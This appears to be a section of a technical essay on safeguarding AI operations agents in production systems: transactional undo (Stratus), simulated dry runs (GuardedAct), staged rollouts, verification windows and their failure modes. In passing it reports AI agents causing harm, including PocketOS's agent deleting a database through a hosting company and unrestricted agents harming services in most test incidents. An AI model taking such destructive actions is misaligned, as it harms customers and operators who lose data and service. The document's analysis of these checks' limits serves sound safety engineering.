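Stratus groups its commands into transactions. It records the state before the first command, runs the commands, and measures severity again. If severity is the same or lower, it keeps the changes. Otherwise, an undo agent works backwards through a list of the changes and restores each object's recorded state.

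Chen and colleagues call the resulting guarantee "transactional no-regression". Every state between transactions is at most as severe as the state in which Stratus found the system. The proof is short: each transaction either ends at the same or a lower severity, or Stratus returns the system to where it was. The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- **One writer.** Only one agent can change the system at a time.
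- **Faithful undo.** The undo agent restores the earlier state exactly.
- **Short transactions.** Each contains at most 20 commands.

Stratus can enforce the limit on commands by itself and makes its own agents take turns, but an autoscaler or an engineer may still change the cluster during a transaction. Suppose Stratus raises the payment service from ten copies to twelve, and the autoscaler then raises it to fifteen because traffic is growing. If Stratus undoes its change by restoring ten copies, it also removes the three that the autoscaler added. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly says that when several agents' actions interleave, undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others.

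The proof also assumes that the system stays the same while Stratus only reads from it. In a live cluster, another machine can fail or a sale can increase traffic during the investigation, so severity can rise above its starting level even if Stratus changes nothing.

The guarantee doesn't protect customers while a transaction is running. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, Stratus scales a service to zero, installs a bad image and scales it back up. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30 before the undo returns it to 15. Other agents see only the 15 before and after, but anyone who tries to use the service in between gets an error.

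The experiments nevertheless make a good case for undo. On the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, using the 2024 model GPT-4o, the results were:

| Version of Stratus | Problems repaired |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 15.4% |
| Several attempts without undo | 23.1% |
| Several attempts, undoing each failure | 69.2% |

Stratus's success rate more than quadrupled when it retried from the system's original state, but barely rose when it retried on a system damaged by its last repair. The next best agent repaired 46.2% of problems. However, Stratus took an average of 13.5 minutes and needed at least five retries on more than 30% of problems. On a live service, customers would experience each failed attempt.

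On ITBench, Stratus repaired 50% of 18 problems, compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. Chen and colleagues report that eight of these repairs worked because restarting the pod removed the planted fault. Zhao and colleagues add that nobody has measured the guarantee in production.

### A restart that starts a retry storm

A dry run would have accepted each of the four pod deletions that started the shop's retry storm. A simulation could have revealed the danger, but only if the simulated checkout service retried failed requests as the real one does.

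Suppose the simulation simply replays the recorded load of 750 requests a second, and the new pods take 30 seconds to start. Six pods can handle 600, so 4,500 requests are waiting when the replacements arrive. The ten pods then clear the queue at 250 requests a second:

$$\frac{30 \times 150}{1{,}000 - 750} = 18 \text{ seconds}$$

The simulated service recovers after 48 seconds, within the minute that GuardedAct simulates. In the real cluster, the retries triple the load and the service stays overloaded. Traffic recorded before an action can't contain the retries that the action will cause, and Cai and colleagues don't describe any retries in their stubs. They do acknowledge that replayed measurements only approximate production.

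A model can include client retries. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for a reply, then retry up to three times. After a 200-second surge to 20 requests a second, the queue stays full for at least another 600 seconds.

Their mathematical model of this server tracks only the number of requests in the system and the number of failed requests waiting for another try. For each combination of the two, it calculates whether the queue is more likely to shrink or grow. This calculation can take milliseconds, whereas a realistic load test can take a day or more to set up and run. The model can also test a remedy, and it predicts that the queue will drain if the operator cuts new requests to 8 a second.

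An agent could consult such a model before a restart, but engineers would have to build it before the incident. The model needs the service's real timeouts, retry limits and queue sizes. Alvaro and colleagues found that they also had to calibrate it against simulation runs to get accurate predictions. Their recovery-time estimates can take hours to compute for the largest systems, which is too slow for most outages.

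Dai and colleagues' method would detect the danger only if its training records included similar restarts that had gone wrong. Those records came from repairs in isolated copies of Train Ticket, so they're unlikely to include a storm that occurs only under a busy shop's traffic.

Stratus would notice the alerts and try to undo the deletion, but there would be nothing to undo, because the Deployment never changed and Kubernetes would already have replaced the four pods. The stored configuration would be the same as before the deletion, but severity would be much higher, so undo would not be faithful and the guarantee would fail. At best, undo can reverse the trigger, and that doesn't end a failure that has become metastable.

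### A rollback across a database change

If release 42 has renamed a database column, rolling back to release 41 makes every payment fail. A dry run of the rollback still passes, because the column isn't part of the Deployment. GuardedAct's stubs don't have database tables. If GuardedAct treated the rollback as a configuration rollback, the rollback's score of at least 0.90 would let it run without review.

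A better test could still predict this failure easily. The agent could start release 41 connected to an empty copy of the current database and send it one test payment, which would fail at the first query. This test needs only the right table structure, not the realistic traffic needed to predict the retry storm.

Stratus would also handle the simple version well. Payments would fail immediately after the rollback, severity would rise, and the undo agent would restore release 42, which still matches the database. Customers would lose several minutes of payments, and the service would be slow again.

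Undoing the rollback is harder if release 41 works but stores payments in a format that release 42 can't read. After ten minutes, the agent notices another problem and returns to release 42. The Deployment is exactly as it was, but release 42 can't read the payments from those ten minutes. Restoring the database from a snapshot taken before the rollback would make it readable again, but would also erase every payment made after the snapshot.

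*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested this kind of mistake on small files and databases. In one experiment, an agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its earlier state but destroyed the other person's row. An undo program that only checked whether the database matched its earlier state would have recorded a success.

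The results for files were similar. Restoring a saved copy erased any work that someone had done since. A more careful method compared the original, the agent's version and the current version. It preserved later changes in other paragraphs, and when two changes overlapped, it left the decision to a person. The tests used prepared files and a fixed order of changes, so they show how undo can lose data but don't measure how often this happens.

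Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have saved the complete earlier state, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the change. A payment service rarely meets the last condition for long, because restoring the database doesn't take back a confirmation that a customer has already received.

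### A deletion

Kubernetes accepts dry runs for deletions, but a successful one confirms only that the agent is allowed to delete the object, not who is using it. PocketOS's agent sent its deletion request to a hosting company, so a Kubernetes dry run couldn't have checked it.

The other methods mostly keep the agent from deleting things. GuardedAct's list of repairs includes no deletions. In the method of Dai and colleagues, the prediction models should disagree about an action with few past examples, and that disagreement would send the action to a person. Stratus rejects destructive commands that it can't reverse, or changes them into ones it can. For example, if an agent asks to delete a file, Stratus moves the file to a backup volume.

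That substitution would have spared PocketOS most of its trouble. Moving the database would still have interrupted bookings, but someone could have moved it back within minutes. The substitution works only if the software recognizes the command as a deletion, and Chen and colleagues concede that their rules may miss some destructive actions.

When an action can't be exactly reversed, a system may still be able to compensate for it by taking a new action that offsets the harm. A refund compensates for a double charge, though the customer was short of money in the meantime. The *Five-Plane* architecture sorts actions in advance by whether the system can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for those it can't compensate for at all, such as a deletion without a backup.

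Even a complete backup lacks any data recorded after it was made. A rental firm that restores last night's copy at noon loses the morning's bookings. If it takes bookings on paper while it waits for the restore, someone has to combine them with the restored ones afterwards, as PocketOS's customers had to do.

### How long should an agent check the result?

Undo depends on noticing the harm in time. The research systems check for between half a minute and five minutes, which suits sudden failures better than slow ones. Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, whose system restarts services in a safe order, uses one of the shorter periods:

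| System | What the check looks for | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler's restart system | Errors or delays more than 10% worse than before the action | 30 seconds in a row, after a 5-second grace period |
| Dai and colleagues' policy | Measurements back to normal | 60 seconds |
| GuardedAct | Delays within 20% of their level before the incident and errors below 1%, in three checks 10 seconds apart | 5 minutes |
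| Stratus | No alert, successful user requests and healthy pods | At the end of each repair |

Restarting release 42 would pass all four checks, because the memory leak takes hours to slow payments again. Stratus combines three kinds of evidence because each is weak alone, but all three would indicate a healthy service just after the restart.

Checking a service for longer after an agent changes it would catch more slow faults, but would also make the change more dangerous to undo. After five minutes, the agent can usually reverse its last change without disturbing much else. After five hours, engineers may have shipped a fix, customers may have made thousands of payments, and the autoscaler may have changed the number of copies of the service several times. Reversing the change at that point may do more harm than leaving it in place, even if it is clear by then that the change was harmful.

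An agent can partly avoid this by looking for a trend as well as a current failure. Suppose a payment pod starts at 200 megabytes of memory, grows by 100 megabytes an hour and has a limit of 1,000. It will reach the limit in eight hours. Half an hour after the restart, payments are still fast, but memory has grown by 50 megabytes, so the agent can calculate that the problem will return. This works for a steady leak, but not for a monthly refund job that will fail for the first time in three weeks.

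### Trying one pod or one zone first

Staged application means making a change in a small part of the system and checking the result before continuing. An agent might move one of ten payment pods to release 41, or restart the service in one zone (a separate group of machines, often in its own building) before the others. A bad change would then affect perhaps a tenth of payments instead of all of them. Unlike a simulation, the test uses the real customers, retries and database.

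This would have prevented the shop's retry storm. With one pod missing, the other nine can carry 900 requests a second. If the agent deletes the next pod only after the replacement is ready and has filled its cache, the service always has enough capacity.

Bindschaedler's system applies the same idea to groups of services. In production records from Alibaba, restarting one service affected a median of eight services and a maximum of 177. The system works out the restart order from records of individual requests, and restarts each service before the services that call it. It restarts at most five services at a time, and moves traffic away from any service with more than 20 callers before restarting it.

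In tests on a sample social network, agents with unrestricted tools caused harm in 90% of 30 incidents. Agents that had to use Bindschaedler's system caused none in another 30, though the true harm rate could still be as high as 12%. The order and the batch size may not explain the improvement. Raising or lowering the limits by half made no difference, and Bindschaedler instead credits the short list of seven permitted actions. The test traffic was only about 30 requests a second, so the results provide little evidence about retry storms in a busy shop.

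The request records can also be incomplete. When monitoring saved only half the requests, it revealed just 46% of the links between services. With links missing, the system may leave out a service that needs to restart with the others. Even with complete records, "a reversible action can still cause harm before reversal", as Bindschaedler warns.

Staging an action works poorly when the part changed first shares a resource with the rest. If the pod running release 41 writes unreadable payments to the shared database, all nine pods running release 42 will encounter them, even though the agent limited how many requests release 41 handles. Adding pods in stages can also fail to reveal a shortage of database connections early, because the first few extra pods work normally and the failure appears only once the connection pool is empty.

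The trial may also miss a rare fault. Suppose release 41 fails only on payments in one currency, and the shop receives six such payments an hour. One is likely to arrive during a ten-minute trial, but it has only a one-in-ten chance of reaching the trial pod, so the agent would usually see no errors and continue. Sending the trial pod a synthetic payment in each currency would be a better test than waiting longer.

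Google's cloud outage on 12 June 2025 shows how a staged release can pass without testing the faulty code. Google had released new quota-checking code region by region from 29 May, but the part that failed ran only after a certain policy change, according to the company's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025). That change came two weeks later, and Google's systems copied it around the world almost instantly instead of region by region, according to the copy of the report on Ventrata's status page.

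Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and turned off the faulty code within 40. Most regions recovered within two hours. In the us-central1 region, however, the restarting programs all queried the same database at once and overwhelmed it, according to Cyber Security News. Restarting them in small groups would have spread out the queries.

Deletions are the hardest actions to carry out in stages, because an agent can't usefully delete a tenth of a database to see whether anyone needs it. It can first cut off access and leave the data in place for a few days, so that an engineer can restore access immediately if a service fails. However, a program that reads the data once a month may not fail until the data is gone.
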